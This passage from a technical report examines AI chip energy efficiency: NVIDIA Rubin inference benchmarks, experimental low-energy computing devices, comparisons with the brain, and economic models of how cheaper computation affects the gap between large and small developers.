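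The model was DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, with no follow-up questions. CoreWeave counted only the output tokens, but divided them by the power of all the chips, including those that processed the prompts. InferenceX normally counts only the chips that generate the answers, so Ibarra and colleagues recalculated their figures to match. The power figures cover the whole facility and assume the same cooling overhead for every rack.

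| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Rubin's output per megawatt relative to GB300, July 2026 | Relative to GB200, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | about 2 times | under 3 times at the lowest speeds |
| 150 | between 2 and 4 times | about 10 times |
| 200 | about 4 times | about 6 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

NVIDIA's claim of a tenfold gain, the figure for 150 tokens a second in the last column, compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. By July 2026, Blackwell racks were already producing 2.5 to 5 times as much per megawatt as that baseline at the same speed, partly because of the GB300's better chips, but with much of the gain coming from software. The older baseline is arguably fair, since Rubin's software is also immature and will probably improve. But someone choosing between Blackwell and Rubin racks in July 2026 would have got two to four times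 as much per megawatt from Rubin at most speeds.

The 5.4-fold gain is also a poor guide to typical use, because 300 tokens a second is about as fast as a GB300 can go. It can serve so few users at that speed that almost any faster system would look far better. But the choice of model may have understated Rubin's advantage. Ibarra and colleagues argue that Rubin's larger and faster memory should help more with newer models, which have trillions of parameters, and with long conversations.

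At 300 tokens a second per user, Rubin produced 96,446 tokens a second per megawatt, or about 10 joules per token. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so an output token and the eight prompt tokens that go with it take about 0.7 trillion operations. At Rubin's FP4 rating, those operations would use about 0.04 joules, or 0.1 with Epoch AI's building overhead. The rack therefore used about a hundred times as much energy as the rating implies. Most of the difference comes from running at high speed, which requires small batches.

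### Results since July

The newer tests imitate coding agents, which call a model many times in a row during a task. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so a system with room to keep the cache avoids a lot of computation.

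Their tests of two Blackwell chips show how much the memory left for cached tokens matters. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but its servers could hold about twice as many cached tokens (43 million against 22 million) because the model's parameters take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions running at once, 91% of what a B300 server needed was in its fastest memory, compared with 73% for a B200 server running only 196 sessions.

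Later figures for Rubin range widely:

- In August, NVIDIA reported up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on AgentX at 160 tokens a second per user, pending review by SemiAnalysis.
- In October, vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running models, reported 7.8 times the GB200's output per chip on AgentX at matched speeds. NVIDIA was a co-author. Going by the chips' rated power, that is roughly four to five times per watt.
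- In November, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported a gain of more than tenfold in output per watt on the agent test in MLPerf Endpoints.

All three come at least partly from NVIDIA, and they use different baselines and speeds. The thirtyfold figure may have the same weakness as the 5.4-fold one, if 160 tokens a second is close to the GB300's limit with such long inputs. Still, Rubin's lead seems larger for agents than for the short exchanges in the July comparison, as Ibarra and colleagues expected.

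Training has improved much less. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin trains models up to twice as fast as the B300's generation in the MLPerf training benchmark. *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes one test in which both generations used 1,024 chips. But a Rubin chip draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, while a B300 draws 1,100 watts in an eight-chip server and more in a rack. Training per joule has therefore less than doubled, and perhaps hardly risen at all.

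### Capacity to run agents

Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips show the same difference. Li's November 2026 Epoch AI analysis, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The estimate combines chip sales with an index of how much agent work each type of chip can do. The index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Nexithon Technologies reports that it gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Even if a GB300 drew twice as much power as an H100, it would do about 12 times as much agent work per watt.

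Part of that advantage comes from the links between chips. In the index, a GB300 in a rack of 72 linked chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, although both use the same silicon. A larger linked group can divide a model's parameters among more chips, which leaves more memory on each chip for caches.

Newer chips account for most of the difference between 4.6 and 2.6. The gap is smaller than one might expect from the GB300's score because the world's stock already included newer chips at the start of the year, and many of the chips added since evidently had lower scores than the GB300. If the initial stock had been all H100s and every addition had been a GB300, agent capacity would have grown about 17-fold. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow, which makes sense because replacing old chips raises the average less once most of the stock is new.

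Li's figure comes from a model, not from measurements of working data centres. It depends on the type of agent work the index assumes, and it describes what the chips could do if their owners used them well. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agent workloads differ widely in how much memory they need for a given amount of arithmetic, so a different mix of tasks would give a different growth rate.

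### How much room is left

Doubling utilisation from 25 to 50% and cutting the building ratio from 1.4 to 1.1 would give about 2.5 times as much training per joule without changing the chips. No real site could reach the upper bound of about ten times as much, which would require perfect utilisation and every watt reaching the AI chips.

Inference probably has more room to improve, because software improvements keep producing large savings on existing hardware. NVIDIA improved its MLPerf results 2.7-fold through software alone, according to The Decoder. An NVIDIA text reprinted by IT-Online reports gains of up to fivefold in four months for GB200 racks at high speeds per user. In a test described by Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. Adding shared storage for the cache raised output per chip-hour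 3.7-fold, because without it 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work.

These gains overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the possible improvement. Companies also publicise their best cases. A further three- to tenfold improvement in agent work per joule on today's chips seems plausible, though that is a judgement and not a measured limit.

Faster memory and better links could further improve efficiency. Reading a bit at 5 picojoules uses nearly two billion times the Landauer limit, so thermodynamics does not prevent large improvements. The time memory takes to respond is a more immediate problem. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while response time has not improved. This matters most to users who want very fast answers, because their requests run in small batches, which leave the chip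 little other work while it waits for memory.

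## Devices that might pass the silicon limit: evidence from prototypes

Ho and colleagues' silicon limit covers only digital chips that discard the energy of every signal. Several kinds of experimental device recover that energy or replace digital arithmetic with another physical process. The working prototypes are tiny compared with an AI chip, and the largest savings that companies quote are calculated, not measured.

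### Recycling the energy of each signal

An adiabatic circuit saves energy by changing its voltages gradually. In an ordinary gate, the full supply voltage appears across the circuit's resistance at once, and the rush of current wastes ½CV². If the supply voltage rises along with the voltage on the capacitor, the difference between them stays small, and so does the loss. For a steady rise over a time T, much longer than the circuit's natural charging time RC, the loss is about:

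energy lost ≈ (RC/T) × CV²

Taking ten times as long to charge the circuit cuts the energy loss tenfold. The supply then lowers its voltage equally slowly, and the charge flows back to it. The supply can store the returned energy in a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth.

A circuit can recover a capacitor's charge with little loss only if the supply starts at the capacitor's voltage, so it needs a record of which bit the capacitor holds. If the logic has erased that record, the charge is wasted. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for adiabatic circuits, points out that each such erasure wastes about as much energy as an ordinary switching operation, far more than kT ln 2. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to use reversible logic even at energies thousands of times above the Landauer limit. Reversible logic requires extra wires and outputs, as well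 as additional steps to undo each computation, and the tool estimates whether the recovered energy justifies these additions.

Vaire Computing, a London company, tested an adiabatic reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it drew around 30% less power than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the same silicon.

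Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which retells an EE Times report, gives separate results for two test circuits. An array of capacitors used 44% less energy than with a conventional supply (a factor of 1.77), and an adder used 29% less (a factor of 1.41), so the 30% figure probably refers to the adder. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reports that Vaire had expected a 50% saving, based on simulations it ran before the chip arrived. The chip's only logic was adders and shift registers, which move bits along a line, and Vaire had not optimised either.

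A 30% saving is only about as much as TSMC expects from one new manufacturing generation. But Ice River's results show that energy recovery can work in an ordinary 22-nanometre silicon process, which was only an assumption in earlier estimates.

Ice River runs at 500 million cycles a second, so it would need nearly four times as many circuits to make up for the H100's faster clock, plus the extra circuits that reversible logic needs. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, has calculated that running more chips more slowly still saves energy overall. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that cooler chips could sit closer together, which would save space and shorten the wires. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing chips closer raises the cost. Since the extra chips would cost more than the electricity they saved, this approach better suits buyers limited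 by power supply than those limited by budget.

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) reports a step beyond adders, a complete neural network built on a chip, though with only 16 neurons and 816 connections. The network sorts 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white images of arrows by which of four directions they point. The size of a capacitor represents the strength of each connection. Accuracy was above 95% on the five chips tested, compared with 98.65% for the same network in software.

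The researchers measured the chip's energy use by charging a capacitor on the circuit board and recording how far its voltage fell as the chip worked. Over 30 classifications, the chip used 2.1 times less energy than a simulated conventional version. Over 500 classifications without recharging the capacitor, it used 6.8 times less, but by then the supply voltage had dropped, which would save energy in a conventional chip too. Two of the five chips became unreliable after 70 to 100 classifications.

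Both results leave out the energy lost in the power supply. Raghav and colleagues' simulations show how much difference that makes. The table gives averages across their four test images.

| Simulated energy for 30 classifications | Picojoules | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional version | 1,282 | – |
| Adiabatic version, without supply losses | 470 | 2.7 times |
| Adiabatic version, with supply losses | 727 | 1.8 times |

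Adding the same loss to the measured result would reduce its saving from 2.1 times to roughly 1.5 times. The measurements also exclude the energy that the chip's comparators, which turn each neuron's voltage into a 0 or 1, draw from an ordinary supply. But the simulation of the conventional version omits some of the stray capacitance of a finished chip, which biases the comparison against the adiabatic version.

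The chip also runs at only a million cycles a second. At that speed, it would take more than ten million chips to match the 8-bit speed of a single Rubin. A newer process than the 130-nanometre one used here would fit more neurons on each chip, but the chip would still need to switch slowly.

### Analog arithmetic in memory and with light

Analog in-memory computing does arithmetic where the parameters are stored, so the chip does not have to fetch them. Each memory cell holds a parameter as an electrical conductance G. Applying a voltage V makes a current G × V flow, which is a multiplication, and joining the outputs of many cells to one wire adds their currents:

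I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that an analog cell made of two transistors and a capacitor could replace the thousands of switching events in a digital multiplication and addition with a few charge transfers. They set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, compared with 10 to 100 picojoules for present systems. This comparison overstates the new device's advantage, since Rubin's FP4 rating already works out to 66 femtojoules per operation, although a working system uses more. The analog figure is also a device-level estimate, and they say reaching it would require transistors designed for different purposes from today's.

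Measured results exist for small arrays, including a 2020 chip with 256 neurons and about 65,000 connections stored in resistive memory. Raghav and colleagues' survey of earlier chips lists its energy as 0.0139 femtojoules per multiplication and addition. That is less than half the energy a single modern transistor uses to switch, so the unit should almost certainly be picojoules, which makes the figure about 14 femtojoules. Rubin's FP8 rating implies about 260 femtojoules for the same step, nearly twenty times as much. However, the analog chip's advantage is for a small array, and a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than a million of them.

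Converting the results back to digital form takes energy as well. Suppose an array adds 256 products on one wire and a converter reads the total to 8 bits, using 1 picojoule. That is about 4 femtojoules per multiplication. But once thermal noise sets the limit, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as much energy, so reading the total to 12 bits would take 256 picojoules, or 1 picojoule per multiplication, which is more than an H100 uses at 8 bits. Recording the sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers exactly would take 24 bits, so an efficient analog chip has to round heavily, and its designers have to find models that work despite the rounding.

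Storing parameters in the arithmetic circuits also leaves the memory traffic from the key-value cache, which grows with every token. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, the parameters accounted for nearly all the energy per token for a lone user, but very little for a batch of long conversations. In-memory computing could therefore save most of the energy for a lone user but almost none for a busy data centre, unless the cache moved into the array too. The array would then need constant rewriting, and changing a resistive memory cell can take up to a picojoule, according to *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (Chen, Leugering and colleagues, 2024).

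Optical devices can also multiply and add. A modulator multiplies a beam's brightness by a parameter, and a detector adds the beams it collects. A beam doesn't have to charge a wire, so sending a signal further across a chip takes little extra energy. The energy losses come from lasers, modulators and converters, and the parameters usually still come from electronic memory. Optical parts are also micrometres wide, much larger than transistors.

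In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described an optical processor that could run standard image and language models, performing about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is roughly 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half the H100's rating. The processor is good evidence that optical arithmetic can be accurate enough for real models, but it does not show an energy saving.

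### Hardware that samples from thermal noise

Probabilistic computers make use of thermal noise, which ordinary chips spend energy to keep from changing their bits. Their basic part is the p-bit, a circuit that fluctuates randomly between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on the p-bits connected to it. A network of p-bits moves between patterns of 0s and 1s, visiting some much more often than others. Training adjusts the connections until the common patterns are useful ones, such as plausible images. The user reads the network's state to get an answer.

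Hardware built for random sampling suits AI models that rely on it, such as diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. Extropic (2025), an American company that makes such hardware, argues that graphics chips are bad at sampling and that today's AI algorithms became dominant partly because they fit those chips.

Fairly large prototypes already exist. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a network of 18 chips that behaves as one computer. But energy comparisons often cover only part of the computation. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) compares how much energy different kinds of hardware use to generate random samples, and states that its figures don't cover running a complete diffusion model.

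The best-known claim for this technology comes from *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. In it, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) calculated that a computer of Extropic's design could match a graphics chip on a simple benchmark of small black-and-white clothing pictures while using about 10,000 times less energy. They estimated the Extropic computer's energy use by analysing a proposed design, not by running the task on a finished computer.

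Language models are a much harder test because they depend on multiplying matrices. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) adapts models resembling transformers, the usual design for language models, to the company's Z1 chip and reports energy savings of more than 100 times. The company presents the paper as a study of how Z1 "could potentially be used", so the figure is best read as a projection. Z1 would also share the computation with ordinary chips. If it took over the part that had used 90% of the energy and cut that part's use a hundredfold, the total would fall only about ninefold.

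Z1's precision is also a problem, because it produces ordinary numbers by averaging many readings of random bits. The typical error of an average of N independent readings is at most 1/(2√N), so halving the error takes four times as many readings. An error of 1/32, roughly 4-bit precision, takes up to 256 readings, and an error of 1/512, roughly 8-bit precision, takes up to 65,536. Each reading must therefore use very little energy for the method to beat digital arithmetic, and the advantage shrinks quickly as the required precision rises.

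Normal Computing, another American company, uses circuits whose voltages vary continuously instead of flipping between 0 and 1. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes its first machine, a set of eight coupled circuits. If the energy of the circuits is ½xᵀAx, where x lists the voltages and the matrix A describes the coupling, thermal noise makes the voltages vary together in a pattern given by:

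covariance of x = kT × A⁻¹

Measuring how the voltages vary therefore gives the inverse of A, a calculation that takes a digital computer many steps. But a machine with eight circuits can invert only a matrix with eight rows, and language models use matrices with thousands of rows. The field is still early, as the title of *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) suggests.

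### Superconducting circuits

A superconductor has no electrical resistance at low temperature, so a steady current can flow through it without producing heat. Superconducting circuits can store a bit as a small circulating current and send signals along wires with almost no loss.

Amir (October 2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reported on a memory bit of this kind that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. It works at about 4 kelvin (−269°C). If the minimum is the Landauer limit at that temperature, each flip takes about 2 × 10⁻²² joules, less than a tenth of the limit at room temperature.

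The refrigerator cancels much of this advantage. Even a perfect one would bring the total energy back to five times the room-temperature limit, and real ones use several hundred joules or more to remove each joule of heat at 4 kelvin. At 500 joules per joule removed, a flip would take about 0.1 attojoules, still around 300 times less than a current transistor needs to switch. The same refrigerator would reduce the claimed advantage over today's chips from a million times to about two thousand. This estimate leaves out the control electronics and the heat that leaks in along cables.

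A processor also needs logic, where the saving is less clear. A switch in the best-known type of superconducting logic uses around 0.2 attojoules. Including the energy used by the same refrigerator raises this to 100 attojoules, two or three times what a modern transistor uses, so any saving would have to come mainly from the wires. Superconducting memory also takes up a lot of space, so a large model might have to be stored outside the refrigerator and its parameters sent to the chip through cables.

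### Training inside the memory

Training repeatedly changes a model's parameters, so hardware that reads them using little energy solves only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues analyse learning-in-memory, a proposal that aims to reduce the energy needed to change them.

Each update to an ordinary memory cell has to overcome the high energy barrier that protects the stored value. In learning-in-memory, the barriers start low, so thermal noise can move the parameters while the training signal steers them in a useful direction. As the model improves and needs fewer changes, the barriers rise and fix the parameters in place. Researchers have built an array of memory cells with adjustable barriers and measured the effect.

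Chen and colleagues estimate that this method could train a "brain-scale" model, with 10¹⁵ parameters, on 10⁸ to 10⁹ joules. That is 28 to 280 kilowatt-hours, or about one to nine days' electricity for an American home. It is a theoretical estimate that rests on three main assumptions:

- Training takes about 10²⁸ operations.
- The memory can adjust its barriers to match the progress of training.
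- The energy needed to change parameters is the main cost.

The assumed number of operations looks much too low. Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 10²⁸ operations would cover only 1.7 trillion tokens. Developers already train far smaller models on more than ten trillion tokens. A model that used only a few of its parameters at a time could process more tokens with the same number of operations, but the projection would then depend on the model using that design.

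The total energy is also extremely low, averaging between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation over 10²⁸ operations. The bottom of that range is below Forethought's thermodynamic minimum for an 8-bit operation that discards its inputs, so ordinary digital circuits could not do the arithmetic with that little energy.

The comparison with current hardware is also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues put the energy used by conventional training at 10¹⁶ joules in their text and 10¹⁷ in a caption. Their summary gives a saving of six to seven orders of magnitude, but either baseline implies at least seven. The analysis is a useful argument that changing parameters could take less energy than it does now, but it can't support a forecast of how much energy training will use.

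### The brain as a comparison

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers often cite it as proof that computers could be far more efficient. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, tests this by counting synaptic events, the signals that pass through the connections between neurons. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying a signal 0.7 times a second on average:

0.7 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹² events per joule

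With 10¹⁵ synapses the result is 3.5 × 10¹³. Most of the 170 AI chips in his survey fall below this range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach the bottom of it. Rubin's ratings of 7.6 trillion operations per joule at FP8 and 15.2 trillion at FP4 are well inside it. If one synaptic event corresponds to a multiplication and an addition together, Rubin's figures halve but stay within the range.

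A synaptic event and a FLOP are not equivalent, though. A FLOP gives a precise, repeatable result from two numbers. A synapse releases its chemical signal at random, and sometimes releases none. The signal's effect depends on its timing, the other signals arriving with it and the synapse's recent activity. The same event can also strengthen or weaken the connection, which in a computer would be a separate training step. One event might therefore do the work of many FLOPs. But a synapse's strength holds only about 4.7 bits of information, so some of that complexity may contribute little to the computation.

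The chip and brain figures also count operations differently. A chip's rating includes multiplications by zero, while the brain estimate leaves out silent synapses, even though silence can carry information. The brain's 20 watts cover everything it does, including storing memories, whereas a chip's rating is for peak speed on data already in place.

Olin-Ammentorp also compares the two by output. A person speaking 200 words a minute uses about 6 joules of brain energy per word, and the language models he examined use less than that on recent NVIDIA chips. The comparison is rough because a brain also sees, hears and controls a body while it talks, and because the models' low energy per word depends on batching many requests together.

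The brain is weak evidence that arithmetic itself can use much less energy. It uses 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per event, which is seven or eight orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. If a 4-bit operation counts as one event, Ho and colleagues' central estimate for silicon is more than a hundred times lower than the top of the brain's range.

The brain is stronger evidence that memory and learning can take less energy. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest single AI chip in his survey, and the brain uses that memory without batching. At 100 watts, a human body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters. By the earlier estimate for an H100 data centre, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes nearly 9,000 times as much, although the model is also trained on far more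 text than any person could read.

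## Economic models of who gains from cheaper computation

More efficient chips would let each joule do more arithmetic, but who benefits depends on what else developers have to pay for and on how much a model improves with more computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of the question. It relates what a developer spends on training to how well the trained model performs:

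performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and represents the price-performance of hardware. The function f_a converts operations into performance and represents the quality of the training algorithms. Both improve over time. Performance here is a directly measurable quantity, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, such as writing working software, which can appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

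### The access effect and the performance effect

An improvement in either function makes a given level of performance cost less (the access effect) and lets a given budget buy more performance (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect shifts the curve to the left and the performance effect shifts it upwards. These are two ways of describing the same shift, so an improvement that everyone shares normally helps the biggest spenders as well as the smallest.

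The access effect can be large. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better hardware accounted for a small part of this 200-fold fall. By Pilz and colleagues' figures, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of four over the period. Better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together these imply a 160-fold fall, close to the actual one.

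Pilz and colleagues show how the two effects combine by imagining a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. A useful ability, "Capability X", appears once performance passes some threshold. If training a model with Capability X costs $10 billion at first and the cost falls tenfold every two years, the company, with $1 billion to spend, gets it after two years. The firm, with $10 million, gets it after six, and the individual, with $10,000, after twelve. By then the company's budget goes a million times further than it did at the start, and the company can still buy 100,000 times as much computation as the individual.

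Epoch AI projects that developers will have announced about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by early 2027, and over 200 by early 2030. This is roughly what one would expect from the access effect with a fixed threshold. But Epoch also assumes that budgets will grow, and it counts models rather than developers, so a few large companies could account for many of the models.

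The leaders lose their advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so bigger budgets have bought almost no improvement since then. The ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled app with a fixed set of commands doesn't benefit from better recognition of rare words.

A company that matches the leader's performance may still be unable to compete with it. An early entrant can build its model into products that people already use, as Google did with its search engine and office software, making it inconvenient for customers to switch. It can also use early profits to grow until its costs are lower than anyone else's. In fields such as share trading and litigation, where the reward comes from beating an opponent, even a tiny lead can be valuable.

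The basic model also assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone has the same chips and algorithms. Both assumptions make small developers' prospects look better than they are. Pilz and colleagues cite a training cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

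Small developers don't have to train a model to use one. They can pay for access to someone else's or download an open-weight model. Releasing a model's parameters spares everyone else the cost of training it, so a single company's decision could widen access more than several years of cheaper chips.

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, so their model gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

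### Electricity's share of the cost

Energy efficiency affects this model through f_h, the number of operations that a dollar buys. Let s be electricity's share of the total cost. If chips become n times as energy-efficient and nothing else changes, then:

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − s + s/n

The saving can never exceed s, however large n becomes, and doubling the efficiency is enough to get half of it.

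A training run of 10²⁶ FP8 operations on Rubin chips would take about 4 million chip-hours. This assumes 40% utilisation, at which each chip performs 7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 2.5 × 10¹⁹ an hour. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including the hardware, the data centre and electricity, so the run would cost about $14.2 million.

The run uses about 10 gigawatt-hours if each chip accounts for 2.5 kilowatts, a figure based on NVIDIA's numbers for a whole site. American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At that price, the electricity costs just under $1 million, or nearly 7% of the total cost.

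A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency is about as much as Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves for silicon. If the price and speed of chips stayed the same, a gain that large would cut the electricity bill to about $5,000 but lower the total cost of the run by less than 7%, to $13.2 million.

This run is 12 to 23 times cheaper than the H100 run of the same size described at the start. Rubin is faster and uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers here, and the example assumes higher utilisation and the cost of owning the chips instead of renting them. The total also excludes the cost of experiments and other research.

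In Epoch AI's cost model of a typical one-gigawatt data centre in the United States, electricity is also 7% of the total cost, or about $590 million out of $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes that the computing equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to that, and that the owner pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity's share rises with the life of the equipment, from 5% of about $13 billion a year if it lasts three years to 8% of $7 billion a year if it lasts seven.

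These figures understate the possible saving a little, because a site that uses less power also needs less cooling equipment and smaller substations. But even if all power-dependent costs made up 20% of the total, a 200-fold gain could not save more than 20%.

Electricity would make up a much larger share of the cost if everything else became much cheaper. If all the other costs of the Rubin run fell tenfold, the run would cost $2.3 million, and electricity would account for 42% of that.

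A new chip usually does more work for the same power, so its buyer needs fewer chips as well as less electricity. The buyer's savings then depend on the chip's price. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin costs its owner 1.9 times as much per hour as a GB200 and 1.5 times as much as a GB300. Compared with a GB200 running 2025 software, Rubin did ten times as much work per megawatt and nearly eight times as much per dollar, so owners would keep most of the gain. The comparison doesn't cover renters, who pay market prices.

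### When power is the limit

The electricity bill is a poor measure of what efficiency is worth to a developer that cannot get more power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the American grid can't add capacity fast enough for AI companies, so the largest companies will have to generate power on site. SemiAnalysis reports that large amounts of computing capacity available at short notice cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn more than $100 billion per gigawatt a year by selling access to models running on GB300s.

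A gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $0.8 billion at the EIA's price. If efficiency doubled, a one-gigawatt developer could produce the same output and save about $0.4 billion on electricity, or use the same power to produce output worth another $100 billion. The $100 billion is revenue, not profit, and assumes that customers would buy twice as much at the same price. Even so, the difference explains why companies short of power care so much about output per watt.

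To see how this affects access, suppose that one developer has a megawatt of power and another has a gigawatt. A gigawatt is about a thirtieth of the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. One megawatt can run 400 Rubins. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform:

400 × 7 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

| Operations in 90 days | 1 megawatt | 1 gigawatt |
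|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
| After a 200-fold gain in efficiency | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10³⁰ |

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The small site could at first manage less than a twentieth of that, and after the gain nearly nine times that. But the large site could still do 1,000 times as much as the small one.

The cost depends on how chips achieve the gain. If each chip does 200 times as much work for the same power and price, the small site's run still costs about $3 million. If each chip instead does the same work on a two-hundredth of the power, the site needs 80,000 chips rather than 400, and using them for 90 days costs about $575 million. The large site would need 80 million chips, which would cost $575 billion. Neither developer could be expected to pay these amounts, so money would replace power as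 the limit. Adiabatic chips, which save energy by switching slowly, would be closer to the second case unless they became very cheap to make.

### The argument that capabilities converge

A thousandfold lead in computation matters only if it makes a model noticeably better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that such leads will eventually make little difference. "Meek" models are those trained or run on small budgets.

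Their argument starts from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to past training runs:

L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of operations used in training, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computation can lower, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in C removes 30% of the remaining loss above the floor, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

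Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer that starts at $1,000 and spends more each year. They use three yearly growth rates:

- Better hardware multiplies the operations per dollar by 1.4.
- Better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying the operations by 2.8.
- The frontier developer multiplies its spending by 3.57.

The small developer's effective computation therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold. If C₀ is what $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ operations, the gap in loss after t years is:

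gap = 1,070 × C₀^(−0.155) × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

At first the frontier developer's loss falls faster, so the gap widens. Later the frontier developer has little loss left to remove, and the small developer catches up. The gap is widest when:

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

| Years | Frontier developer's spending | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
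| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The spending in the last row is impossible, since $110 trillion is roughly what the world produces in a year. The argument still holds if the frontier developer's spending stops growing, because the gap keeps shrinking for as long as both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues find that halting the growth after five years changes the gap very little.

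The argument depends on progress that everyone shares. Hardware provides about a quarter of that progress, measured in orders of magnitude. If hardware stopped improving at the start, the gap would be widest after 4.1 years instead of 3.3. If algorithms stopped improving as well, the small developer's models would never get better and the gap would never close.

More recent growth rates hardly change the result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, which moves the turning point to 3.2 years. The scaling-law exponent matters more. Replacing 0.155 with 0.057, the exponent from an earlier scaling law, delays the turning point to nine or ten years.

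The same formula shows what a single large gain in efficiency would do. If everyone can suddenly perform 200 times as many operations, each developer's loss above the floor shrinks by the same factor, and so does the gap between them:

200^(−0.155) ≈ 0.44

The gap in loss between the one-megawatt and one-gigawatt sites would fall from 0.083 to 0.037, even though the larger site would still have 1,000 times as much computation. With the smaller exponent, the gap would shrink only to 74% of its original size.

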